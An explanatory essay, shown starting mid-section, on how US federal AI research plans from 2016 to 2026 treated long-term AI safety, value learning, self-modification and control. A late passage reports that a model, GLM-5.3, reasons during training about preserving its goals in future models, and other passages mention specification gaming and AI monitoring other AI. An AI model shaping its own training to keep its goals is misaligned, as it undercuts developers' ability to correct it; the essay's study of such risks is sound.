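|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 18% |
| Quiet roads | 50% | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 | 82% |

The program divides each result by the sum of the results, 0.179, to get the last column. It should now suggest the quiet road but remain open to revising that suggestion.

The answer depends heavily on the program's assumptions. If it assumed that drivers always follow their preference, it would find these three trips impossible for either kind of driver. If the motorway was closed on the two days when the driver took the quiet road, those two trips are not evidence of a preference, and the remaining one makes speed the more likely preference, at 73 percent. A program that did not know about the closure would confidently infer the wrong preference.

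Sotala and Yampolskiy raised the deeper problems that people's desires change and contradict one another. People also have desires about their desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug but wish not to want it, and a system that only watched the addict's behaviour would learn to supply the drug. Sotala and Yampolskiy still judged value learning the most reliable long-term approach, if researchers could make it work, because it was the only one of its kind that seemed to allow for the complexity of human values.

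The task force wanted systems to learn the values of their "users", which leaves out everyone else. For example, a system that correctly infers a burglar's intentions is not safe for the burglar's neighbours. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later research agenda, presents many of its projects as approaches to the priorities of Russell and his co-authors. It treats systems that serve several people with different interests as a separate case.

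By 2026, AI companies were using a simple form of value learning on a large scale. People compare two answers from a chatbot, and a second program learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices. In the usual model, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If 75 percent of people prefer A, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The company then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers.

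The scores describe choices people have already made, and a system may later face very different ones. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models to test how far alignment training carries over. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its results on that test but not in separate audits. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, so training can carry over to a new kind of situation, at least in one test. But Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts.

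### Values that survive self-modification

A system that rewrites itself may accidentally damage its own goals. If a hospital program is meant to protect patients' privacy and rewrites itself to run faster, the new version should protect privacy as well as the old one did. Even a small risk of losing the goal in each rewrite becomes large over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent.

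This is why the task force wanted proof. Sotala and Yampolskiy described systems that, before changing themselves, would have to prove that the change would not harm their goals and that every later version would follow the same rule. One such design, the Gödel machine, may rewrite any part of itself, but only after formally proving that the rewrite will further its goals. Another, GOLEM, makes only changes that it predicts will serve its original goal better. Its designer, Ben Goertzel, argued that it would either keep that goal or stop acting.

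Russell and colleagues pointed out a mathematical obstacle, which comes from Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof. Let $T$ be the rules of proof that a system uses, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $T$ can prove the statement $\varphi$. The system is considering a successor that uses the same rules and acts on whatever it proves. Before approving the successor, the system would like to know that if the successor proves a plan safe, the plan really is safe. In symbols, it wants to prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every plan. But a result related to Gödel's, Löb's theorem, states that for any consistent set of rules strong enough to do arithmetic:

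$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

So the system can give this guarantee only for plans that it can already prove safe. It can't give its successor general approval in advance, which it would need to do if the successor would think of plans that it could not. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the last. Russell and his co-authors did not know whether anyone could overcome this problem.

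A valid proof may rest on a false assumption. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure and attackers later broke, because the proofs did not describe how people actually used the protocols. Proving that a program still respects human values would be harder, since someone would first have to define those values precisely. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it might be impossible but recommended trying, because they saw no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

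Stable values are also dangerous if they are the wrong ones. Russell and his co-authors wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people switch them off or change their goals. The task force left this out, although the Future of Humanity Institute had also asked for it under the name "interruptibility". The task force asked for systems that refuse to change their own values. In principle, such systems could still let people change those values, and people's ability to make corrections matters at least as much as the refusal.

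Something like this problem has since appeared in a real model. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. That is close to what the task force had asked for, but without any proof, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

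### What the task force left out

The task force attached no budget or deadline to the long-term safety paragraph and made no agency responsible for the research. Its two recommendations did little to change this. In the first, it asked agencies to develop a framework for carrying out Strategies 1 to 6, which include long-term safety. It wrote that "funding programs may need to be established" and that NITRD "should consider" forming a working group on AI. The second recommendation was about the supply of researchers. The Subcommittee that had ordered the plan could not supervise the work for long, because its charter ran only until 31 July 2017, according to slides from the HPC User Forum.

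The paragraph also set no measure of success, although officials had described the National Science and Technology Council's plan in its covering letter as a framework for tracking progress. Progress on some of the needs would have been fairly easy to measure. An agency could have planted 100 faults in a test system and counted how many a monitor caught, or compared a program's guesses about people's preferences with what those people later chose. Progress on provable resistance would have been harder to measure, but the task force could at least have asked for a proof about a very simple self-modifying program.

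Private money had arrived faster. Four days after the open letter appeared, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants to carry out the letter's recommendations, as Stop Killer Robots reported. The Future of Life Institute was to administer the money.

Most of the 2016 plan had the same omissions, because the task force left budgets and research agendas to the agencies. The omissions mattered less where an agency already had a programme. DARPA could continue its work on cyberattacks, and NASA its work on detecting faults, whether or not anyone set a deadline. The task force named no agency that was already working on value learning or on confining self-improving systems, so someone would have had to start new programmes on those subjects.

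## The officials behind the two documents

The National Science and Technology Council named the people who worked on each document but did not say who wrote which passage. Ed Felten, who led the work on the 2016 report, later described himself as a sceptic about the Singularity. Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force that drafted the 2016 plan, had worked on threats to human survival at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Their backgrounds may not explain why the two documents differ on long-term risk, because the groups overlapped and the two men's public remarks were closer than their careers suggest.

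### Two groups under one committee

| | The 2016 report | The 2016 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI | NITRD Task Force on AI |
| Co-chairs | Ed Felten (OSTP), Michael Garris (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Lynne Parker (National Science Foundation), Jason Matheny (IARPA) |
| Staff | Terah Lyons, executive secretary | Faisal D'Souza, technical coordinator |
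| Signed the covering letter | John Holdren, Megan Smith | Bryan Biegel (NITRD), James Kurose (National Science Foundation) |

Both groups worked under the National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology, and Holdren chaired the council. The Subcommittee ordered the plan, and Garris, its co-chair, also sat on the task force. He is the only person named on both lists, but others may have worked on both documents, because the council named only the Subcommittee's leaders in the 2016 report and listed the other members by agency. Several of those agencies, including NASA, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, also had people on the task force. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which includes IARPA, also had a seat on the Subcommittee.

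In the 2016 plan, the National Science and Technology Council named ten task force members besides the two chairs, as well as the technical coordinator and 17 other people who had helped to write, edit and review the text. Five of the 17 came from the National Science Foundation, where Parker headed the division for information and intelligent systems.

### Ed Felten and Megan Smith

Felten was a Princeton computer scientist who had spent decades exposing faults in systems already in use. He had testified against Microsoft over its dominance of web browsers and challenged voting machine makers over security. In Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he called himself the "quarterback" of the administration's AI work and said it had probably taken more of his time than anything else.

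Felten did not mention the warnings about superintelligence when he announced the project in May 2016. In the April 2017 interview, he gave three motives for the reports: intense interest from companies, rapid progress in the laboratory, and the long-term concerns of people like Hawking and Musk. He said that public talk of losing control to a superhuman machine "motivates government taking a look". He named no particular book or letter, recalling only that the idea was "in the air". If his memory was right, the warnings helped to start the work even though he did not find them convincing.

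An attendee at the Pittsburgh workshop reported that Felten considered both a "robot apocalypse" and mass unemployment unlikely. Despite his doubts about mass unemployment, the administration published a report on automation and jobs.

In January 2018 Felten began a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that he, like many computer scientists, was a "Singularity skeptic". One of his arguments, which Boing Boing reprinted in *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018), was based on computer chess. For more than 30 years, computing power and algorithms' performance had grown exponentially, but chess programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line. Exponential improvements in what goes into an AI system may therefore produce only steady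 improvement in what it can do.

Chess ratings use the Elo scale. A player who is $d$ points ahead of an opponent can expect to win this share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 100-point lead gives the stronger player a 64 percent chance of winning, the figure Felten used. But each extra 400 points multiplies that player's odds by ten. A program that gained 400 points every decade would have odds of 10 to 1 against its version from ten years earlier, 100 to 1 against the one from twenty years earlier, and 1,000 to 1 against the one from thirty years earlier. This progress is linear in ratings but exponential in odds, so the argument depends partly on which measure matters.

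Chess programs also did not design their successors. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 points and takes two years, ratings rise by a steady 25 points a year. But if better programs help engineers, so that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the first ten doublings take 13 years and the next ten take less than five. In principle, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 years.

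In practice this would stop at some point, because factories can't make chips infinitely fast. But how far it would go first depends on how much each generation speeds up the next, which the history of chess programs doesn't show. Felten's example is good evidence that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, but much weaker evidence that one is unlikely.

Felten's view is very close to the council's footnote on the intelligence explosion in the 2016 report. He may have written it, though many computer scientists would have agreed with it. After he left the government, he still compared AI's importance to that of the internet and mobile computing, which counts against Bill Hibbard's suspicion that officials had played down AI to avoid alarming the public.

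Megan Smith had signed the letter that called human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. In November 2017, ten months after leaving office, she said that the robot apocalypse Musk and Hawking were talking about "could happen" (Fortune, 2017). Her remark showed that she took the possibility seriously, but it did not contradict the letter, since a catastrophe could come after 2036.

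Smith hoped to prevent it by bringing more kinds of people into AI and thinking harder about what values people want. Her business partner, Puneet Kaur Ahira, said only about 10,000 people in roughly seven countries were writing all the world's AI. A broader group might choose better values, but it would still need a reliable way to give them to a machine. The task force had asked for research on that problem. Smith accepted that people might not be able to control AI even if they followed her advice, but she thought they should at least try.

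### Jason Matheny

Matheny had degrees in public health and business and a doctorate in applied economics. He had worked at the World Bank and a biosecurity centre and co-founded two biotechnology companies before he joined IARPA, and he became its director in 2015. Earlier he had worked for the Future of Humanity Institute on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2007 he published the paper "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction". He was still involved in those circles in 2016, when he spoke in San Francisco at EA Global, a conference for people who try to work out how to do the most good.

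More than a year after the plan came out, Matheny took part in *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Belfer Center's public conversation at Harvard. An AI researcher in the audience asked whether the 2016 documents were dead because they had Obama's name on them. Matheny called himself one of the co-authors and said the plan still informed agencies' decisions about what to fund.

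The moderator, Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, had earlier read Matheny three quotations. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, Musk that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, and Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's doomsday talk irresponsible. Rosenbach asked who was right, and Matheny asked for a fourth option. He said he worried less about Skynet than about "digital Flubber", a reference to the uncontrollable rubber in a film comedy. He meant machines that go wrong because programmers specified the task badly or sensors gave them false data. He said trading programs and automated power grids had already gone out of control.

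Soares and Bostrom also worried about bad specification, which they thought could be catastrophic in a highly capable machine, so Matheny had not necessarily put superintelligence aside, even if he sounded as though he had. He may have considered the ordinary version of the problem more urgent, or easier to explain to a general audience. He was very worried about one present danger, automation in the control of nuclear weapons. His example was Perimeter, a Russian system for retaliating automatically if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. He said that in past false alarms a person had looked at the data every time and realised that it made no sense.

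Matheny said that before IARPA funded any research, its staff asked how somebody could misuse the technology and under what conditions they would regret having created it. The second question is especially hard to answer for MICrONS, IARPA's brain-mapping programme on how animals learn, which Gordon Irlam had raised concerns about in his comments to the White House. Matheny hoped the programme would help to explain how a toddler can recognise a chair without seeing a thousand examples. He expected many of IARPA's investments in machine learning to pay off in about ten years, which was the kind of success Irlam feared. Matheny had worked on existential risk for years but was still willing to fund research that could bring general AI closer.

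### What Obama thought

President Obama gave his own view in an interview with *Wired*, whose November 2016 issue he guest-edited. He spoke with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, the conversation appeared online on 12 October, the day the White House released the two documents.

MIRI quoted Obama's remarks on advanced AI. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. If that took three decades or five, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

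Obama's view was more relaxed than the council's advice, which called for research on managing advanced AI as well as monitoring for milestones. His confidence also depended on having a long warning, but machines might reach a milestone only shortly before general AI arrived.

Obama's staff probably influenced this answer. Felten's work included briefing White House officials, and Ito named both Felten and Smith as members of the President's "amazing team". The council also used the word "prudence" when it advised paying some attention to harmful superintelligence. The word is too common to prove anything, but the two positions are so similar that the 2016 report's judgment was probably the general view in the White House and not just Felten's.

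### Why the two answers differ

The simplest explanation is that a sceptic wrote one passage and someone who worried about extinction wrote the other. Reasonable circumstantial evidence suggests that Matheny was responsible for the long-term safety paragraph. He knew the research on extreme risks, and Bostrom's group had informally advised IARPA in the year before the plan. In Pittsburgh he had named four requirements for AI systems that nearly match the headings in the paper by Russell and colleagues, which the task force cited.

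**But it is only an inference that Matheny wrote the passage.** The task force did not credit it to anyone, and Matheny did not say at Harvard that he wrote it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, says in its biography *Dr. Jason Matheny* that he "co-led" the plan, but he could have done so without working on the passage. The council named 30 people who worked on the plan, and any of them could have taken the four research needs from published surveys.

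The two groups also read some of the same work. The Subcommittee cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, and a review of 95 predictions about when general AI would arrive. Kaj Sotala co-wrote that review and the survey of safety proposals that most resembles the long-term safety paragraph. The Subcommittee therefore knew of researchers who took superintelligence seriously when it wrote the 2016 report.

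The 2016 report even shows signs of IARPA's influence. In its chapter on monitoring AI, the council suggested forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to predict events. At Harvard, Matheny explained that IARPA ran such tournaments because too many people had shown him slides proving that they could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001. The council also cited an article about a US intelligence programme that searched patents and papers for the next big technologies. Matheny or a colleague may have contributed to the chapter through the intelligence office's seat on the Subcommittee, which would mean that IARPA had a part in both documents.

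The groups' different tasks explain more of the difference between the documents than their leaders' opinions do. The Subcommittee was advising agencies on what to do now, while the task force was looking for research that companies would not pay for. Their leaders were also used to different timescales. Felten arrived at the White House in 2015 as the government began responding to a huge theft of its personnel records, and he once took a taxi there straight from the airport because of a national security matter. IARPA's research took five to ten years to produce results, and Matheny was free to look for problems that were not yet crises.

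One person could have written both passages without being inconsistent, since a government can put off acting on a risk and still fund research into it. But companies neglect many long-term subjects, and the task force's instructions don't explain why it chose self-improving machines from among them. Someone had to know about the subject and think it was worth including.

The public comments may have helped. The task force listed the request for information among its sources, along with public meetings, published research, suggestions from agencies and a survey of agencies by the budget office. The comments would have shown officials that serious researchers wanted public money for long-term safety, though the plan's wording is closer to that of the published papers.

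The difference between the two documents is also easy to exaggerate. Both groups thought general AI was decades away, both wanted research on how to manage it, and neither proposed to regulate it. They differed mainly in their reasoning. The Subcommittee argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not long-term fears about AI are justified, and the case for much of the task force's research conflicts with that argument.

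Most likely, the two groups had different tasks, and somebody on the task force knew the literature on AI safety. Holdren and the other senior officials had little reason to object, because the paragraph had no budget attached and they could accept it without deciding how seriously to take the danger.

### Where they went next

Felten was back at Princeton by April 2017 as director of CITP. He planned to study fairness and accountability in automated decisions, and he told Princeton Alumni Weekly about a project to forecast which kinds of jobs automation would affect, and when. Smith became chief executive of shift7, a company that tries to get more Americans involved in technology.

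Parker moved to OSTP and stayed in the government under President Trump. By December 2018 she was the office's assistant director for AI, and she announced that an update of the plan was coming, according to Global Government Forum's *US national AI strategy rethink slated for spring 2019* (2018).

Matheny later joined the White House Select Committee on AI, which was created in 2018, and Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that same year. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, he then held three posts in the Biden White House, including deputy director for national security at OSTP.

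In 2022 he became president of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that advises governments. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) listed his priorities as making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the declining role of facts in public life. He was still president in April 2026 (RAND, 2026).

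## How later editions of the plan treated long-term safety

The 2019 edition, published under President Trump, reprinted the long-term safety paragraph word for word. The 2023 edition, published under President Biden, replaced it with a passage that named existential risk from artificial general intelligence but left out all four research needs. In 2025, the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the plan again, but no new edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

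| Edition | Administration | Strategies | Public responses | Wording on long-term safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Obama | 7 | 161 | Heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", with four research needs |
| 2019 | Trump | 8 | Nearly 50 | Same heading and same paragraph |
| 2023 | Biden | 9 | Over 60 | No heading; "existential risk" is one of several long-term risks that "need additional research" |
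| Not yet published | Trump | Unknown | 333 | Unknown |

### The 2019 update

In August 2018 the Trump administration directed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a new group of agency heads within the National Science and Technology Council, to revise the 2016 plan. The committee published its update in June 2019. In the covering letter, Michael Kratsios, the President's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote that the seven original strategies would continue and that nobody had asked to remove any. The committee added an eighth, on partnerships between the government, universities, companies and allied countries. The update dealt only with research priorities and recommended no policy, so it did not revisit the 2016 report's judgment on superintelligence.

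For the National Science and Technology Council's 2019 edition, the committee mainly added to the plan. It put new text, marked "2019 Update", at the start of the old strategies and printed most of the 2016 text underneath. Strategy 4 therefore still ends with the old heading and the same 93 words on systems that modify themselves. The committee also kept the footnote that cites four works on AI safety and, in Strategy 3, the task force's misquotation of Russell and colleagues.

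The paragraph's survival is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the Trump administration worried about self-improving machines. But the editors did revise Strategy 4, removing the box about NASA's fault detector and adding a note that the government was updating its cybersecurity research plan. They could have cut the long-term safety paragraph just as easily. Both co-chairs of the 2016 task force were also still close to the work, since Lynne Parker had moved to OSTP and Jason Matheny had joined the Select Committee. There is no record of whether either of them defended the paragraph.

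In the new text for Strategy 4, the committee wrote that much of what researchers had learned since 2016 consisted of new problems. It wrote that people could make an AI system do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing or reveal the wrong thing, and that technical solutions "remain elusive". An attacker can make a system do the wrong thing by subtly altering an image, or learn the wrong thing by corrupting its training data. An attacker can also make it reveal the wrong thing through model inversion, which means working backwards from the system's answers to the private data behind them. For example, someone who can query a face-recognition program many times may be able to reconstruct the face of a person in its training photos.

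The committee also warned that a larger system inherits the weaknesses of its AI components, and that some components need extremely low error rates because they process so much data. For example, if a bank handles 10 million honest payments a day, a fraud detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them will flag 10,000 a day.

Most of the new text concerned attackers and reliability, but in one passage the committee looked further ahead. It wanted safe methods for the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" that would keep pace with AI's capability, and it asked for new ways to test "increasingly powerful systems". The 2016 task force had requested containment, or confinement, only for systems that modify themselves. The committee improved on this by requesting it for AI in general, but did not connect its request with the older paragraph two pages later.

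The plan was less convincing on how to measure safety. It called for defining safe objectives by designers' goals, safe operation by users' habits, and safe metrics by evaluators' understanding, so that officials and the public could judge the results for themselves. This works as long as evaluators understand the system they are testing, but the researchers who asked for work on scalable oversight in 2016 were worried about situations where people can no longer check everything a system does.

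The committee listed new agency programmes under Strategy 4, on subjects such as automated vehicles and attacks on AI, but none specifically on the four needs in the long-term safety paragraph.

### What AAAI said in 2018

The government asked for comments on the 2016 plan in September 2018. According to the committee, many respondents endorsed the plan's approach, and common themes included trustworthy AI, access to data, the workforce and partnerships with companies. The committee did not mention long-term risk in its summary.

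AAAI, the society of AI researchers, did discuss long-term safety in its response, which appears in NITRD's collection of the comments, *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). AAAI repeated much of what it had told the White House in 2016, including that most AI researchers were sceptical of "superintelligent AI", and still described Bostrom's four-year-old book as "recent". It thought successes such as AlphaGo had given people the false impression that AI systems had general intelligence.

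AAAI nevertheless repeated its request for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. It suggested using AI to watch other AI systems for dangerous behaviour and shut them down safely. It also said that self-monitoring, one of the four needs listed in the long-term paragraph, might be essential for ordinary systems that keep learning after their release. It was more doubtful about mathematical proof, because existing formal verification methods have trouble with software that adapts, plans and learns. This gives a reason to think that another of the four needs, values that are provably resistant to self-modification, would be very hard to achieve.

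The committee probably borrowed from this response. AAAI had recommended studying "existing practices in safety engineering in other engineering fields". The committee wrote that engineers might benefit from borrowing "existing practices in safety engineering in other fields", and both texts then mentioned "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". But the committee did not share AAAI's view that loss of control was an ordinary engineering problem. It wrote that problems specific to AI would require new techniques for testing and proof, but it did not take up AAAI's request for a new discipline.

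### The 2023 update

The Biden administration published the next edition in May 2023, this time rewriting the old text. The new edition reduced Strategy 4 from five research areas to two, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI", and removed the heading on long-term safety and the paragraph beneath it.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) ends its part on building safe AI with a new 89-word passage. The council wrote that long-term risks remained, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or in some other way. Another long-term risk it named was that AI might become so entangled in daily life that it caused large-scale social or environmental problems nobody could predict. The council also listed specification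 gaming, or reward hacking, in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the task.

The council concluded that all these risks were "difficult to quantify currently and need additional research". It did not say what the research should be, and it left long-term risk out of the description of Strategy 4 in the executive summary.

The 2016 plan listed research topics without describing what might happen if nobody pursued them. The 2023 plan described the possible consequences but named no research topics, which makes it less useful to an official designing a funding programme. Using the 2016 plan, the official could invite proposals on value learning or confinement, and researchers would know what to send. An invitation to study "existential risk" could bring in anything from mathematical proofs to surveys of expert opinion. Since the council's only complaint about the risks was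 that they were hard to quantify, an official might reasonably conclude that it mainly wanted better estimates, which can help the government decide how much to spend on prevention but don't make any system safer.

The 2023 plan improved on the 2016 paragraph in some respects. It acknowledged that the development of general AI could threaten humanity's survival, while an official who read only the 2016 paragraph might have thought the worst outcome was a software fault. A researcher could cite this acknowledgment when asking an agency for money. The words "or other means" also corrected the 2016 paragraph's assumption that the danger comes only from systems that rewrite their own software.

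However, specification gaming is an odd thing to call a long-term risk, because it already affected existing systems. Amodei and colleagues had noted in 2016 that engineers could often correct it in the simple systems of the time, and the 2016 task force had treated the closely related problem of goal misspecification as a present difficulty. The 2023 editors dropped the list that contained goal misspecification, so Strategy 4 now presented specification gaming alongside the possible end of humanity.

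Some of the four research needs remain in part. The council asked for formal verification and new programming languages that could give assurances of safety, and it wanted developers to monitor systems throughout their use. Under security, it mentioned the lack of good metrics for "goal alignment". Strategy 4 no longer mentions value learning or confining a system while people evaluate it, and it even omits the containment that the 2019 committee had wanted for AI in general.

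In Strategy 1, the council also asked for research that might bring general AI closer. It wanted agencies to keep improving AI for individual tasks while moving toward "the vision of general-purpose AI". Its examples of progress included GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, and it thought the skills of such systems "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". It wanted research to reduce their fabrications and biases, protect them from attacks and explain their answers, but did not mention existential risk in this strategy.

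A system can be general-purpose in this sense and still be far less capable than a person, so the two strategies don't contradict each other. But the council did not discuss how one might lead to the other. If it took the risk in Strategy 4 seriously, it had reason to ask which research in Strategy 1 would increase that risk. According to Matheny, IARPA's staff asked such a question before funding anything.

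### The 2022 comments and the reasons for the change

OSTP had asked for comments on the plan in February 2022. Most of the 60 or so responses dealt with ethical, legal and social questions or with safety and security. In its summary, the council emphasised systems that are safe and transparent, improve equity and respect privacy. It reported no comments about existential risk or general AI.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022) argued that safety research had to look ahead, because AI could cause harm more often as more people used it, and more severe harm as they used it for more important things. It said a catastrophe might become more likely as AI spread into crucial sectors such as agriculture, and as many sectors came to depend on the same general-purpose systems. It did not mention existential risk, general AI or the long-term safety paragraph.

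The institute took a middle position in the disagreement between Amodei and Andrew Critch over whether work on present systems would help with future ones. It expected some safety methods to keep working as AI advanced and others to need adapting. It cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the first group and *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, for the second. This seems sensible, but the institute did not say which methods belonged in which group, which a funder would need to know.

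The institute agreed that value alignment was an important research problem, but also asked, "to whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" The 2016 task force had neglected this question when it asked for systems to learn the values of their "users". The institute explained that a system built to serve one person needs a fundamentally different design from one built to serve society. For example, a navigation program that serves each driver perfectly might send them all through the same quiet village. The council did not answer the question in Strategy 4, where it removed value learning altogether.

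The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute may have influenced the council's warning about AI becoming entangled in daily life, since both were concerned about society's growing dependence on AI. But their wording is different, and others had the same concern.

The National Science and Technology Council did not explain why it removed the four needs or why it added existential risk. The removal may have been a by-product of the general rewriting, since the other old subheadings in Strategy 4 disappeared too. The people involved had also changed. None of the 27 listed members of the writing team came from IARPA, and Matheny had left the White House for RAND in 2022. Two members had some connection with the 2016 work, Faisal D'Souza as the task force's technical coordinator and Michael Littman as a speaker at the Pittsburgh workshop. The council did not say which members wrote the new passage.

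The addition may have been made because existential risk had become much harder to leave out after the comments came in. People sent those comments months before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. The plan mentions GPT-4, so work on the text was still under way after OpenAI released that model in March 2023. That same month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

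### The 2025 call for comments and the AI Action Plan

On 29 April 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office, NITRD's coordination office asked the public, on behalf of OSTP, how to rewrite the 2023 update to make the United States "the unrivaled world leader in AI". Comments were due by 29 May. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* contains 333 responses, about five times as many as in 2022. Officials also planned to consider the more than 10,000 comments submitted for a separate White House strategy, the AI Action Plan.

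According to NITRD, the new research plan would cover the next three to five years. It would aim to speed up innovation, strengthen the economy and national security, promote "human flourishing" and maintain American dominance in AI. The 2016 task force had looked for research that would not produce results for many years, and a shorter horizon leaves less scope for such research. The horizon would exclude safety research for advanced systems only if officials expected those systems to arrive much later.

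The White House released the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Kratsios, who had signed the letter for the 2019 update and now directed OSTP, wrote it with David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*. They recommended that OSTP lead work on a new research plan, which they presented as a way to foster "the next generation of AI breakthroughs", according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

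*America's AI Action Plan* has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, defines interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as ensuring that they remain in human control, and robustness as their ability to withstand attacks from adversaries such as China. The Action Plan recommends that the National Science Foundation, DARPA, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (set up by the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute) give these subjects priority. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the Action Plan also recommends a DARPA programme on them and a high priority for them in the coming research plan.

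This was more specific than the 2023 passage because it named both subjects and agencies. Of the three subjects, control is closest to the long-term safety paragraph. The House committee's definition is broad enough to cover both a drone that loses contact with its operator and a machine far more intelligent than its designers. Self-monitoring and confinement could both count as research on control.

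Value learning does not fit so easily, because control and value alignment are different ways to make a system safe. Control is like locking a shop's till to prevent theft, while value alignment is like hiring honest staff. Control helps even if a system has bad goals, so engineers don't have to solve the difficult problem of specifying good ones. But the controls have to be strong enough to hold the system, so a government that expects AI to become much more capable would want research on both.

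The Action Plan also discussed values, but in a different sense. Under another heading, it called for ensuring that advanced AI "Protects Free Speech and American Values". On the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A system could meet these requirements and still pursue a badly chosen goal, which was the problem that value alignment research was meant to solve.

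A week after the release, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) complained that the Action Plan did not address general AI or superintelligence. It granted that the section on interpretability dealt with parts of the "Black Box problem", the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reaches its results. But it argued that more advanced AI would make this problem worse and that the government urgently needed to understand how. A possible reply is that research on interpretability and control would be useful for advanced systems whether or not the plan named them. In Pittsburgh, Amodei had defended work on present systems in much the same way.

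### No new research plan by December 2026

In January 2026 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the Action Plan, with Kratsios as the only witness. In its briefing, the committee still listed the research plan as a recommendation of the Action Plan, and mentioned only the call for comments as a step towards it.

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August. It found that the administration had completed a public product for seven, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine. Progress on the other 33 could not be verified from public information. The review described new laboratories, wider access to computing and government tests of several Chinese models. It mentioned neither a new research plan nor research on interpretability or control.

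The Wilson Center's review found that agencies had done best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and worst on those that needed construction, money from Congress or agreement with other governments. This makes the delay harder to understand, because a research plan is a document and OSTP had already collected the comments.

OSTP did produce another strategy that August, required by a 2022 law. That strategy, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), sets out how research should support national security. In its overview and its priorities for the battlefield and the homeland, officials treat AI mainly as a source of military advantage. They acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about what some fast-moving technologies will mean for national security and when, but do not discuss long-term AI safety there. Stan (2026), in *The US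 critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that the strategy left out AI models whose weights anyone can download, and expected "the AI plan OSTP still owes" to settle the question. Stan did not say which plan this was, but the research plan is a likely candidate.

In early October the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still featured the 2025 Action Plan on its home page. OSTP has not explained the delay in any of these documents, and the comments it collected don't show which ones it will follow. The Biden administration's 2023 update therefore appears to be the most recent edition, and its sentence on existential risk is still the research plan's latest statement about general AI.

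## What was funded and monitored after 2016

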